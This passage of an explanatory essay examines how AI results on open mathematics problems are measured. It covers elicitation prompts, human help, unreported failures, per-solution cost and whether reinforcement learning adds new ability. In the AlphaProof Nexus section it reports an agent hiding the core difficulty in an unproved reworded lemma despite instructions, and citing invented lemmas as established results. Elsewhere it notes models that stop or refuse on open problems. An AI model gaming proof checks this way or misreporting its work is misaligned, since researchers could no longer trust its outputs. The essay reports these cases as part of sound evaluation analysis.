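The other explanation is that the prompt only led to more search. The mathematician Thomas Bloom suspects that the key step was a small variation on a natural first idea. In comments quoted by The Decoder, he said that a person might have tried the obvious version, seen it fail and moved on, whereas the AI "keeps trying small variations". If this explanation is right, the encouragement helped by keeping 64 agents working, and a program that restarted the model whenever it stopped might have done as well.

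Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that most of the prompt is there to make the model put in the necessary effort. His remark fits either explanation. One could separate them by running the model with and without the encouragement, giving both versions the same number of tokens and restarting any run that stopped early. If the encouraged version still solved more problems, the encouragement would be doing something besides making the model search for longer. OpenAI's prompt document doesn't include this comparison.

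Li and Li's experiment provides some evidence on a much smaller scale. The one-line instruction to produce a correct, complete proof raised the number of problems Qwen solved from 15 to 45 out of 167, and its valid proofs from 18 to 110 out of 668. Its typical answer also became almost four times as long. If Qwen had instead used the same amount of text on extra attempts without the instruction, it might have produced about 70 valid proofs. By this rough estimate, longer answers could account for more than half of the improvement, but probably not all of it.

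The meaning of the added words may not have mattered much, though. The total rose to 46 when Li and Li used only the notice that an earlier attempt had failed, which is not encouraging. The nonsense sentence "Ennui inward evacuates catchier sequel tubing lubbers" raised it to 30. The notice and the instruction together gave only 33. DeepSeek-Prover, trained specifically on writing proofs, went from 29 to 34 with the instruction. A test of encouragement therefore needs a control prompt with irrelevant words of about the same length. Without one, researchers may credit encouragement with an effect that almost any change to the prompt would have had.

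The first explanation is strongest when a model doesn't try at all. Its p is then practically zero whatever its ability, and fresh retries with the same prompt will mostly produce more refusals. Encouragement can get the model to try, but it cannot supply a missing skill. Goedecke modified a small Qwen model to remove its tendency to refuse, and it then attempted an eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 255 moves, but went wrong about halfway through.

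For the cycle double cover conjecture, both explanations are probably partly right. A model that stopped after noting that the problem was open would not have found the proof, and one that tried but had little time might not have either. Failure on a plain prompt is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, which is why elicitation matters in tests of dangerous capabilities.

### Hints and human steering

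OpenAI's prompt also told the model to assume that a complete proof of the conjecture exists. Unlike encouragement, this settles whether to look for a proof or a counterexample. If somebody had known the answer, the line would have given the model one bit of information. Nobody did, so it was a bet, and if the conjecture had been false, the agents would have spent their time looking for a proof that did not exist.

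The prompt also contains some mathematical advice. It warns about closed paths that repeat an edge and so don't count as cycles, and about arguments that simplify a network but create a forbidden single link. These warnings come from people who knew how a proof of this conjecture might go wrong. Most of the other advice, such as to keep pursuing several approaches, would suit almost any open problem. So people contributed something to the result, but the published prompt does not contain the idea behind the proof.

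Olausson and colleagues measured the effect of human advice on GPT-4's repairs. They took 40 GPT-4 programs that had failed their tests and asked 16 people to explain what was wrong, collecting two explanations for each program. GPT-4 then wrote 25 repairs from each explanation. The share of repairs that passed was 33.3% when GPT-4 used its own explanations and 52.6% when it used the human ones. On the hardest tasks, the rate rose from 3.7% to 14.7%.

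Only two of the participants' 80 explanations included code, so they were not simply handing over the answers. Their main advantage was accuracy. Seven of their explanations were obviously wrong, compared with 32 of GPT-4's 80. The participants also suggested large changes of approach somewhat more often. GPT-4 wrote every program, whether the explanation came from a person or from GPT-4, so the extra 19 points measure what the people added, and 52.6% should not be reported as GPT-4's own repair rate.

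A person can also steer without explaining anything, by choosing which line of work to continue. Selecting one of k attempts supplies at most log₂(k) bits, and repeated choices add up. Someone who picks the most promising of four threads at each of ten stages can supply up to 20 bits, as much as a checker that selects one attempt from about a million. How much of this is useful depends on the person's judgment. An expert may recognise a good idea long before there is a proof for Lean to check, so their choice can be valuable even if they write none of the solution.

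The session Knuth describes in "Claude's Cycles" included several kinds of help. Before it began, Filip Stappers had found solutions by computer for every m from 4 to 16, so there was good reason to think a general rule existed. He also kept reminding Claude to update a written plan, which seems to have been useful. In exploration 20, a randomised search found a solution for one small case. By exploration 25, Claude had rejected such searches as unable to produce a general rule. The approach in exploration 27 came close, but exploration 29 showed that it could not work. In exploration 30, Claude went back to the solution from exploration 20 and found a pattern in it, which led to the successful construction in exploration 31.

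During this long repair process, Claude returned to a result from ten explorations earlier and dropped the approach it had been pursuing since. A loop that showed Claude only its previous attempt would have lost that result, and a fresh retry would have had to find it again. Nobody has tested whether Claude would have succeeded without the written plan. If the plan mattered, Stappers's reminders helped produce the solution even though they contained no mathematics.

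Stappers later made a more substantive suggestion for even values of m. Claude had been writing its own search programs, and he proposed using CP-SAT, a solver from Google's open-source tools. Individual solutions then took seconds to find. The suggestion drew on his knowledge of which software suits this kind of problem.

Other people settled the even case by passing work between models. Ho Boon Suan used GPT-5.3-Codex to write a program that produced solutions for even m from 8 upwards, and tested it on every even value up to 200. He then gave the program to GPT-5.4 Pro and asked for a proof that it always works. The model returned a 14-page proof that Ho said he did not have to edit. GPT-5.4 Pro wrote the proof unaided, but it did not have to find the construction, and Ho's tests had already given strong evidence that the construction worked. Saying that GPT-5.4 Pro solved the even case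 on its own would leave out the work of GPT-5.3-Codex and of Ho, who chose what to hand over.

One way to estimate how much a person contributed is to replay the session without some of their messages. In Stappers's case, a simple program could restart Claude after an error and remind it to update the plan. If Claude still found the rule for odd m, those jobs would not need human judgment. The CP-SAT suggestion would need a different test, such as giving the suggestion to a weaker model and checking whether it also starts finding solutions within seconds.

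## Open problems where the failures were counted too

Most announcements of new AI proofs leave out the failures as well as the human help. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) complained that most public evidence about AI and research mathematics does not come from controlled tests, and that "successes are announced and failures are not". He added that the number of attempts and the computing power behind a result are often not disclosed.

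Suppose a laboratory's model has a 0.1% chance of solving each of 1,000 open problems in one attempt, and the laboratory tries each problem once. On average, the model will solve one problem, and it has a 63% chance of solving at least one. If it does, the laboratory can truthfully announce that its model proved an open conjecture on the first attempt. A reader who estimated the model's success rate from that attempt alone would get 100%, a thousand times the true rate. Stopping at the first success makes such estimates too high, and reporting only a solved problem raises them further.

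Publishing the 999 failures would correct only part of this error, because a model that could always solve one of the problems and never the rest would get the same score. The laboratory would have to run the solved problem again to find out whether the model can solve it reliably.

Often nobody knows how many problems were tried. As Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) points out, any hobbyist or mathematician can try a model on a well-known list of open problems. If 1,000 people each try one problem, the person who succeeds has no failures to report.

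A company can count its own attempts but may not publish the number. In August 2026, OpenAI released ten results on long-standing open problems, which its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* calls a selection. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI gave a cost of less than $2,000 for each result, but not the number of problems on which it had spent that much and found nothing. At $2,000 per problem, counting the failures, each of the ten results would have cost $4,000 if OpenAI had tried 20 problems and $40,000 if it had tried 200.

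### One attempt at each of 68 conjectures

Adamczewski and Bloom designed FrontierMath Erdős partly to address Tao's complaint. They fixed the list of 68 conjectures in advance, gave every model the same budget and reported every result. Bloom chose the conjectures from 652 open problems on his website, including only those whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. He had previously criticized using Erdős problems to measure AI progress, because many were obscure and needed only small changes to known techniques. He estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this standard before the test.

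Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It could run programs, check proofs in Lean, hand tasks to copies of itself and search a collection of 476,000 mathematics papers, but it had no internet access. An attempt ended only when Comparator accepted a proof or the model reached a limit, so one attempt could include a long series of repairs.

A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra proved problem 126, about prime factors of sums, for $247, and disproved problem 74 for $218.

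Problem 74 is about infinite networks that are almost two-colorable. For any n points in such a network, one can delete a few links and then give each point one of two colors so that linked points always differ. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that the whole network might still need infinitely many colors, however slowly the permitted number of deletions grew with n. Astra proved that if this number grows slowly enough, three colors always suffice.

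Astra also disproved problem 1, which dated from 1931 and which Erdős had called "perhaps my first serious problem". Adamczewski and Bloom did not count this third solution because it cost $405, which was over their $300 limit. The attempt had run past the limit because of a pricing error. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Adamczewski and Bloom used the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half as high. Attempts that appeared to reach $300 had really cost $545 to $572. With a limit of $500, Astra's score would have been at least three.

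The scores alone barely distinguish the models. The 95% confidence interval is 0.4% to 10% for two successes in 68, and zero to 5% for none in 68.

### Further attempts at the same conjectures

Adamczewski and Bloom then reran Astra on many of the conjectures, with larger budgets and changes to the agent. They do not treat the results as a benchmark score, because the conditions varied and some conjectures had more attempts than others. Astra solved five of the 68 conjectures at least once, including in the original run.

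| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra's successes on problems 74 and 126 were not flukes. These problems were singled out because Astra had solved them in the scored run, so the following counts exclude that run. Astra solved problem 74 in all five further attempts and problem 126 in all three. With 95% confidence, its chance of success on a single attempt (p) was above 55% for problem 74 and above 37% for problem 126. After a quick examination, Adamczewski and Bloom thought that the six disproofs of problem 74, including the one from the scored run, used three distinct arguments, and that the four proofs of problem 126, counted the same way, also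 used three.

These reruns also make the comparison with the other models much clearer. Each of the other four had tried both problems once and failed. If all five models were equally good at these problems, the chance that all the successes would fall among Astra's eight reruns, and all the failures among the other models' eight attempts, would be about one in 4,400. Larger budgets cannot explain the difference, because all of Astra's successes on these two problems cost less than $300. Changes to the agent may have helped a little.

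Every success on the other three conjectures cost at least $300, so Astra's total would have stayed at two if every attempt had stopped at that limit. The increase from two to five therefore depended on longer attempts, although this is not quite conclusive, since the model could see its remaining budget and might have worked faster with less. A report that Astra solved five conjectures "within several attempts" would omit the role of longer attempts.

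### What 172 failures rule out

Of the 63 conjectures that Astra had not solved, 56 had between two and five completed attempts each, for a total of 172 failed attempts.

That is strong evidence about the group but weak evidence about any one conjecture. At 95% confidence, p could still be as high as 78% after two failures, 63% after three, and 45% after five. Showing that p is below 1% on a single conjecture takes 299 failures, which would cost about $90,000 at $300 each, or about $6 million for all 68 conjectures.

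If p were the same for all 56 conjectures, 172 failures would put it below about 1.7%. But p clearly varies between conjectures, and this group includes only those on which every attempt failed. Some conjectures with a moderate p will be missing because Astra happened to solve them, so the pooled figure is probably too low for the kind of problem it seems to describe.

Problems 548 and 571 give a better idea of what another round would achieve. Astra solved each of them once in three attempts, so dropping one attempt at random would lose the solution a third of the time. Across the two problems, the last attempt therefore added about two thirds of a new solution on average, and another attempt at every unsolved conjecture would probably add no more than that. At the average cost so far of roughly $1,100 per completed attempt, such a round would cost about $70,000, or more than $100,000 per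 new solution. This rough estimate is based on two conjectures, but it suggests that retrying with the same model would be a poor investment.

A failed attempt also doesn't mean the model lacked the mathematical idea. Epoch AI gives the example of the unit distance conjecture, which an OpenAI model disproved in May 2026. The written proof was 18 pages, but the later Lean version had 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the proof used. A model with a correct argument could run out of money before finishing it in Lean. The p in this test is the chance of producing a complete Lean proof within the budget, which may be much lower than the chance of finding a proof.

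By October 29, 2026, Epoch AI's list of solutions covered 17 of the 68 conjectures, including the five Astra solved. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release earlier that month, which used a different model. So at least 12 of the conjectures Astra failed on were solvable, and their solutions appeared within about two months.

### What counts as a problem tried

Several other groups have published how many open problems they tried. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, 2026) tested AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system that combines Gemini 3.1 Pro with Lean. They ran it on all the Erdős statements then in Formal Conjectures, a public library of conjectures written in Lean, and on conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). Moalla and colleagues ran h1 on other open problems from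 Formal Conjectures.

The math papers OpenAI released in October came from an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) gives the numbers of problems and results. A week later, First Proof (2026) published its third set of ten research problems that mathematicians had already solved. Its organizers tested GPT-6 Astra both directly and through ProofCouncil, a program that calls it many times.

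| Test | Problems tried | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof Nexus, Erdős statements | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, FrontierMath Erdős scored run | 68 | 2 | 2.9% |
| h1, open targets | 236 | 8 | 3.4% |
| AlphaProof Nexus, OEIS conjectures | 492 | 44 | 8.9% |
| OpenAI's October release | about 4,000 | 372, some in part | about 9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, First Proof | 10 | 7 | 70% |
| ProofCouncil, First Proof | 10 | 9 | 90% |

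Astra solved 3% of one set of problems and 70% of another. Every First Proof problem had a known solution of at most 12 pages, and the systems could answer in ordinary mathematical prose, which human experts graded. Nobody knew whether the FrontierMath Erdős conjectures had short proofs, and the answers had to be in Lean. A solve rate on research problems therefore means little without a description of the problems.

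The choice of problems also affects the 8.9% on OEIS conjectures. According to *OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark that reuses the same problems, Tsoukalas and colleagues started with 2,649 conjectures and asked Gemini to select 500 that were interesting but not famous and looked like good candidates for automated proof. The system might have solved a smaller share of the original list. One mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of the selected conjectures, so the set is less varied than its size suggests.

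Some of the problems counted in a denominator may be misstated. Tsoukalas and colleagues had people review the 44 OEIS statements that the system proved, but *OEIS Open* warns that some of the unproved ones probably contain mistakes. The Lean statement of the Poincaré conjecture in Formal Conjectures was missing a hypothesis, so Moalla and colleagues' program produced a short disproof of it, even though mathematicians have accepted the real conjecture as a theorem for years.

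The number of solved problems needs the same care. AlphaProof Nexus produced valid Lean proofs of nine Erdős statements, but Adamczewski and Bloom found that these came from seven problems, of which it had unambiguously resolved four. Whether it resolved a fifth depends on which definition of density Erdős meant. For the other two, it proved some parts or a variant, but the main problem was still open.

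An earlier Google DeepMind search shows how the same successes can produce different rates. The researchers used AI to screen 700 Erdős conjectures listed as open, then had human experts assess candidate solutions. *LeanMarathon* (2026) cites the result as 13 "meaningfully correct" solutions out of 200 graded candidates, or 6.5%. Jiang and colleagues instead divide the 13 by all 700 conjectures, which gives 1.9% and is closer to the yield of the whole search. They argue that both numbers in that ratio can mislead, because some of the 13 were existing solutions that the AI had found in the literature, and nobody had independently checked that all 700 problems were open.

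The 372 results in OpenAI's October release also include both full and partial solutions. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI described 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. That is about 234 full solutions from 4,000 problems, or 5.9%. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results, or about 156. By October 10, four days after the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues regard such repairs as normal in research mathematics.

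Solving even 5.9% of 4,000 open problems is extraordinary, and the result is easier to interpret than OpenAI's ten results in August because OpenAI published the number of problems it tried. But it published its prompts for only ten of the solved problems, so outsiders can't tell how much mathematical advice the model received on the rest.

### Rerunning only the successes

In the AlphaProof Nexus experiments, Tsoukalas and colleagues ran their most elaborate agent on 353 statements, and it solved nine. This agent ran several provers together, ranked their unfinished proofs and could call AlphaProof, a separate system trained to prove theorems in Lean. They also ran a much simpler agent 100 times on each of the nine solved statements. The simpler agent solved all nine, though at a higher cost on the hardest ones.

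This was good evidence that these nine did not need the elaborate design. But the simple agent never attempted the other 344 statements. It might have solved some that the elaborate agent missed, so its results on the nine do not give a solve rate for the full set. They also don't allow a fair comparison of the two agents, because the test included only statements the elaborate agent had solved.

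Tsoukalas and colleagues also took a random sample of unsolved problems and read the unfinished proofs that the system had ranked highest. In many, the agent had moved the whole difficulty into a supporting lemma that was just the theorem slightly reworded, then left the lemma unproved. It did this even when told not to. Several other proofs relied on lemmas that the agent had made up but described as established results.

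A failed attempt can look nearly finished, with only one `sorry` left in a long file, and still have made no progress on the central problem. A count of failures doesn't distinguish these attempts from ones that were close to success. Reading even a small sample of the failures helps in deciding whether to spend more on the same problem.

### What one solution costs

The published cost of a proof usually covers only the attempt that found it. Astra's 14 successful attempts on FrontierMath Erdős conjectures cost about $4,600, or about 2% of the more than $220,000 spent on all the attempts.

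The scored run cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 for each of its two solutions. This figure is effectively calculated as if every attempt were capped at $300. Because of the pricing error, the actual bill was probably nearer $37,000. Counting all attempts, the cost was at least $44,000 for each of the five solved conjectures. Adamczewski and Bloom suggest that $10,000 may be a modest price for resolving an important open problem, and many mathematicians would probably agree, but paying that amount would not guarantee a solution to a particular conjecture.

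AlphaProof Nexus solved nine Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars each. Tsoukalas and colleagues note that this figure leaves out much of the cost of discovery, because they had to run the system on all 353 statements to find the ones it could solve. If each statement had cost $300, the nine solutions would have cost about $12,000 each. The true figure could well be higher, since unsuccessful searches continued for up to 3,000 rounds.

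OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives a similar average for the October release, about three hours' worth of computation by ChatGPT Pro, a paid version of its chatbot. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that this costs $100 to $1,000 per result. OpenAI's announcement does not give the computation spent on failures, but if the failed problems used the same amount on average, each result would have required about 32 hours, and each full solution about 51 hours.

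First Proof's costs include the failures. Astra answered seven of the ten problems correctly for $36, about $5 per correct answer. ProofCouncil answered nine correctly for $1,888, about $210 per correct answer. The two additional correct answers therefore cost over $900 each.

Whether that is worth paying depends on the value of an answer, but the scores of seven and nine don't show the difference in cost. With only ten problems, chance could account for a gap of two. The gap was also two in the previous batch, where an earlier OpenAI model took Astra's place and answered five correctly for $117, while ProofCouncil answered seven for $3,200.

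Spending more did not help every system. A program built on Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download, cost about $2,000 to run and solved none of the ten problems. Wrong answers lost points in the third batch, to encourage systems to submit nothing when they had no solution, but every answer the Kimi program submitted still contained major errors.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

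The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the seven Millennium Prize problems asks whether a smooth flow can break down under them. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a model more capable than Astra had proved that it can, with speeds becoming infinite in finite time.

Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that about 10,000 agents worked on the problem at a cost of "millions of dollars". Live Science's "Why would you ruin your career?" (September 2026) reported that they took 88 hours. If every agent worked throughout, that is 880,000 hours, or about 100 years of continuous work.

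There are only seven Millennium problems, and mathematicians had solved one of them years earlier, so this success was selected from at most six problems. Axios reports that OpenAI gave its model all the remaining problems after hearing rumors that two had been solved. Even if it tried six and solved one, the rate would be 17%, with a 95% interval from 0.4% to 64%. The result is good evidence that a system of this size could solve at least one of the hardest problems in mathematics, but almost no evidence of how likely it is to solve another.

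The announcement provides even less information about a single agent. If all 10,000 agents had worked independently, each with a 0.007% chance of finding a proof, they would have had an even chance of finding at least one. With a 10% chance each, they would have been practically certain to succeed and would have produced about 1,000 proofs, but the announcement could have been the same. The agents also worked together, so the proof may have combined steps that no one agent could have found alone. In that case, a single agent's chance of finding a proof might be practically zero.

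Part of the idea may also have come from outside OpenAI. Live Science reported that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and that OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the system had a valuable hint, and its success is weaker evidence of what it could do unaided. The dispute doesn't affect the validity of the proof, which a computer has checked.

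The October release provides some of the missing information about smaller efforts. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) quotes a report that OpenAI told Scientific American almost all of those results came from one agent and one prompt. One exception was a major step towards the Riemann hypothesis. So a single agent can solve some open problems, but these results do not show that one could have solved Navier–Stokes.

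OpenAI could measure how often the agents solve the problem by running 100 separate groups of 100 agents and counting how many groups succeed, then repeating the test with single agents. It would need to use a version of the model that had not seen the published proof, and to report the groups that failed.

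## Whether rare successes show an ability the model already has

A model that solves a problem once in several hundred attempts may have a skill it seldom uses, or it may have succeeded by chance. Researchers argue about this mainly because reinforcement learning often turns rare successes into common ones. If the model already had the skill, the training only made it more reliable; otherwise, the model learned something new.

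### The case that training adds no new ability

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with the same models after reinforcement learning in which a checker supplies the rewards. They treated pass@k at a large k as the boundary of what a model can solve by reasoning. If training adds ability, the trained model should solve problems that the base model can't solve even in hundreds of attempts.

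The mathematics experiments tested Llama-3.1-8B and three sizes of Qwen2.5 on six benchmarks, with up to 128 or 1,024 attempts per problem. Other experiments covered programming and questions about images. In all three areas, the trained models were ahead with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate mathematics and science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts.

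In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection, Omni-MATH.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

By step 450, the model solved about 43 fewer of the 821 problems within 256 attempts than it had before training.

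Yue and colleagues also compared which problems each model solved. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23, including all 19 that its trained version solved. For two of the problems, they found that the base model was about as likely to write the trained model's solutions as its own more probable answers. They concluded that the training had sharpened existing abilities and added none. By contrast, a model trained on solutions written by the stronger DeepSeek-R1 stayed ahead of its base model as k grew.

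*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) supports this view with evidence that training changed which outputs were likely but did not reshape the model's internal representations of arithmetic errors.

The evidence that training destroys ability is weaker than the evidence that it adds none. The drop at step 150 is about seven problems. Five other training algorithms gave a pass@256 between 67.0% and 69.7% on the same test. On the easier MATH500, all six algorithms finished slightly above the base model. Yang's reanalysis, described earlier, also found that few published crossings hold up statistically.

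### Every problem is within reach in the limit

A model that gives every token a nonzero probability will eventually solve any problem whose answer fits the length limit, and so will a program that types at random. If eventual success were enough to show an ability, the random program would already have every ability, and training could not add any.

A boundary therefore needs a finite k and a reason for choosing it. Yue and colleagues accept this, but reply that their base models succeed at k = 128 or 1,024, a number of attempts that a laboratory can run, whereas a random typist would need an astronomical number. This answers the comparison with random typing well, but it doesn't explain why the boundary should be at 1,024 rather than 100 or 100,000. A problem with a p of 0.1% has a 23% chance of falling inside the boundary at k = 256, and a 64% chance at k = 1,024.

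The boundary also depends on the sampling settings. Yue and colleagues used top-p sampling, which at each step kept just enough of the most likely tokens to cover 95% of the probability and discarded the rest. A solution that needs even one discarded token has a p of exactly zero, so no number of attempts will produce it. The same model could reach it with a looser setting.

### Right answers from faulty reasoning

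Most of these mathematics tests check only the final answer, which a model can reach by faulty reasoning or, as the guessing baselines showed, by no reasoning at all. Wen, Liu and colleagues therefore proposed CoT-Pass@K in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025). It uses the usual pass@k estimate but counts an attempt as a success only if the answer is correct and so is the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning the model writes before answering.

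One study compared Qwen2.5-32B with a trained version, DAPO-Qwen-32B, and had a smaller model judge each solution's reasoning several times. The base model caught up with the trained one on pass@k. On CoT-Pass@K, which also requires the reasoning to be correct, the trained model stayed ahead at every k up to 1,024 on the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests. The 2025 contest is the better evidence because its problems appeared after the base model's training data ended. Training made little difference on two easier benchmarks, where the base model already found sound solutions within a few attempts, and it did not improve results on Minerva.

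Wen and colleagues explain why rewarding a model only for right answers can improve its reasoning. Suppose 10% of a model's attempts use sound reasoning, which reaches the right answer 90% of the time, while faulty reasoning reaches it 10% of the time. Half of the right answers then come from faulty reasoning. But a sound attempt is nine times as likely to earn the reward as a faulty one, so training makes sound reasoning more common. In their training run, CoT-Pass@K on AIME 2024 rose noticeably within the first 20 steps.

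This explanation is compatible with the sharpening view, because it starts from a model that already reasons soundly some of the time. The stronger evidence of new ability is the gap that remains at k = 1,024, though it comes from only two contests of 30 problems each and depends on a model judge. If the judge's errors are mostly acceptances of faulty reasoning, they probably don't explain the gap, because they should help the base model, which produces more faulty reasoning. The judge may also reject sound solutions that are badly written, which could explain part of the gap.

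Yue and colleagues had checked some of the reasoning by hand and reached a different result. They read the solutions to problems that a model answered correctly in fewer than 5% of attempts. On a set of school problems, the base model solved 25 such problems and used sound reasoning at least once on 24 of them. On AIME 2024, after they removed problems whose answers a model could guess, it used sound reasoning at least once on five of six, not counting another problem that was too unclear to judge.

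Judging whether reasoning is sound is harder than these figures suggest. Yue and colleagues print two of the base model's AIME solutions, chosen from 2,048 attempts, as examples of correct reasoning. In one, a problem about what a town's 900 residents own, the model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel out, giving the right answer, 73. The method is correct, so one could credit the model with knowing how to solve the problem, but this attempt succeeded by luck.

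### When training loses problems and when it gains them

Sharpening doesn't have to make a model fail on problems it could solve before. In an idealized form of the training, the odds of success rise by the same factor on every problem. If the factor is 100, a p of 1% becomes about 50% and a p of 0.01% becomes about 1%, so pass@k rises on every problem. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, attributes such failures to the small number of attempts in real training.

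A training program typically samples eight attempts at each problem. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, all eight fail 92% of the time. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, scores each attempt against the average of its group, so a group of eight failures doesn't change the model. Training on other problems does change it, and may make the correct solution even rarer before the program rewards it.

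Losses should then fall mainly on problems that the base model seldom solves. Zhou reports this pattern. GRPO lowered pass@256 by 39 points on problems that the base model had less than a 10% chance of solving in one attempt but more than a 40% chance of solving within 256. Zhou then kept the model close to its original behavior on any problem where the base model had failed eight times in a row. This removed the loss and raised pass@256 on the whole Omni-MATH test from 68.3% to 73.0%.

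There are two reasons to be cautious about these figures. Zhou counts an average of 654 lost problems in the seldom-solved group but 201 among all problems, which include that group. The paper also shares four GRPO scores with Yue and colleagues. Each of Zhou's scores is an average over three new training runs, yet three of the four match Yue and colleagues' single run to the decimal.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over the same 7,500 problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. About half of the total loss in pass@256 came after pass@1 had almost stopped improving.

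Yuan and colleagues also followed the problems that the base model had failed 256 times. Some became solvable during training, but a larger number of other problems became unsolvable. One success after 256 failures is weak evidence of a change. If the chance of success on each attempt had stayed the same, a single success among the two sets of 256 attempts would fall in the later set half the time. Five successes would all fall there only about 3% of the time.

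Training only on problems with no success in the current eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. Unlike GRPO, the algorithm used makes wrong answers less likely even when all eight attempts fail. A refined version raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more problems out of 30, and left it almost unchanged on three larger benchmarks. So the losses in pass@256 seem avoidable, but this is modest evidence that the training lets the model solve new problems.

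A single training run can show both effects. In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to make a target, using each number exactly once. For example, the player might have to make 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 0.1% | 22.8% |
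| 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% |
| 150 | 32.3% | 45.7% |
| 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% |

Training appears to extend the boundary if a study compares only steps 0 and 275, but to shrink it if the study compares steps 50 and 275. The early rise may have little to do with arithmetic, since fewer than 3% of the base model's answers were in a valid format.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, report clearer gains. They invented puzzles from four algebraic systems, so the models could not have seen the answers before. In one, each state is three letters, and combining two states means adding their letters as numbers from 0 to 25, starting again at 0 after 25. They trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families for 100 steps on single operations only, then tested them on chains of two to five operations.

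After training, models solved 22.6% of the chains that a base model had failed 128 times out of 128. They solved these chains at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of 60%. This is probably because a chain fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time completes five steps 0.24% of the time. If training raises the rate to 70% per step, the model completes the chain 17% of the time. Training also made some Llama and Gemma models worse at single operations they had done well before.

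Wang and colleagues call this a new capability, but that description depends on k, the number of attempts. A model with a 0.24% chance of success per attempt has a 73% chance of failing 128 times in a row, so Wang and colleagues would probably class it as incapable. With 1,024 attempts, the same model has a 92% chance of at least one success, and Yue and colleagues would probably say that it already had the ability. Both groups agree that training made the individual steps more reliable, but they disagree about whether this counts as a new ability.

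### Pass@k as a training target

If ordinary training lowers pass@k at large k, a developer could try rewarding pass@k directly. Yu (2025), in *Pass@k Metric for RLVR*, argues that this is a poor objective. Training follows a gradient, the direction of change in the model that most improves the score. For a single problem, the gradient of pass@k is

k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ × (the gradient of p).

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. On a given problem, training to maximize it pushes the model in the same direction as training for a single attempt, but multiplies the size of the push by an amount that depends on p, the chance that one attempt succeeds. With k = 100, the multiplier is 37 when p is 1% and 0.003 when p is 10%. It is largest when p is close to zero, but then the model almost never produces a success, so there is usually nothing to multiply. Yu recommends using pass@k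 to diagnose models rather than to train them. A low pass@1 with a high pass@k indicates that a model can produce correct solutions but gives them low probability.

The argument applies only to one problem at a time. Over a whole training set, the multiplier shifts effort from easy problems to hard ones, which changes the overall direction. Yuan and colleagues use the same multiplier, averaged over the uncertainty in p, to choose which problems to train on. Pass@k may be useful for allocating training even if it can't produce the missing successes.

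### Whether formal proofs settle the dispute

The objection about faulty reasoning does not apply to formal proofs. Lean would have rejected the faulty sums in the AIME solution even though they cancel out, and a model cannot guess a long proof from a list of common answers. A model may write confused notes before its proof, but Lean checks only the proof. If the formal statement is right and the checker is sound, pass@k for proofs needs no separate check of the reasoning.

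Even when proofs are formally checked, success given unlimited attempts doesn't show ability, since a random typist would eventually write a valid proof. A model can also find a Lean proof by luck, for example by trying `nlinarith` with different arguments until one works.

The closest evidence comes from programming, which Yue and colleagues included because a guessed program is very unlikely to pass every test. The base models overtook the trained ones there too, so faulty reasoning behind short answers can't explain all of the crossings. A wrong program can still pass incomplete tests, so Lean would give a cleaner comparison.

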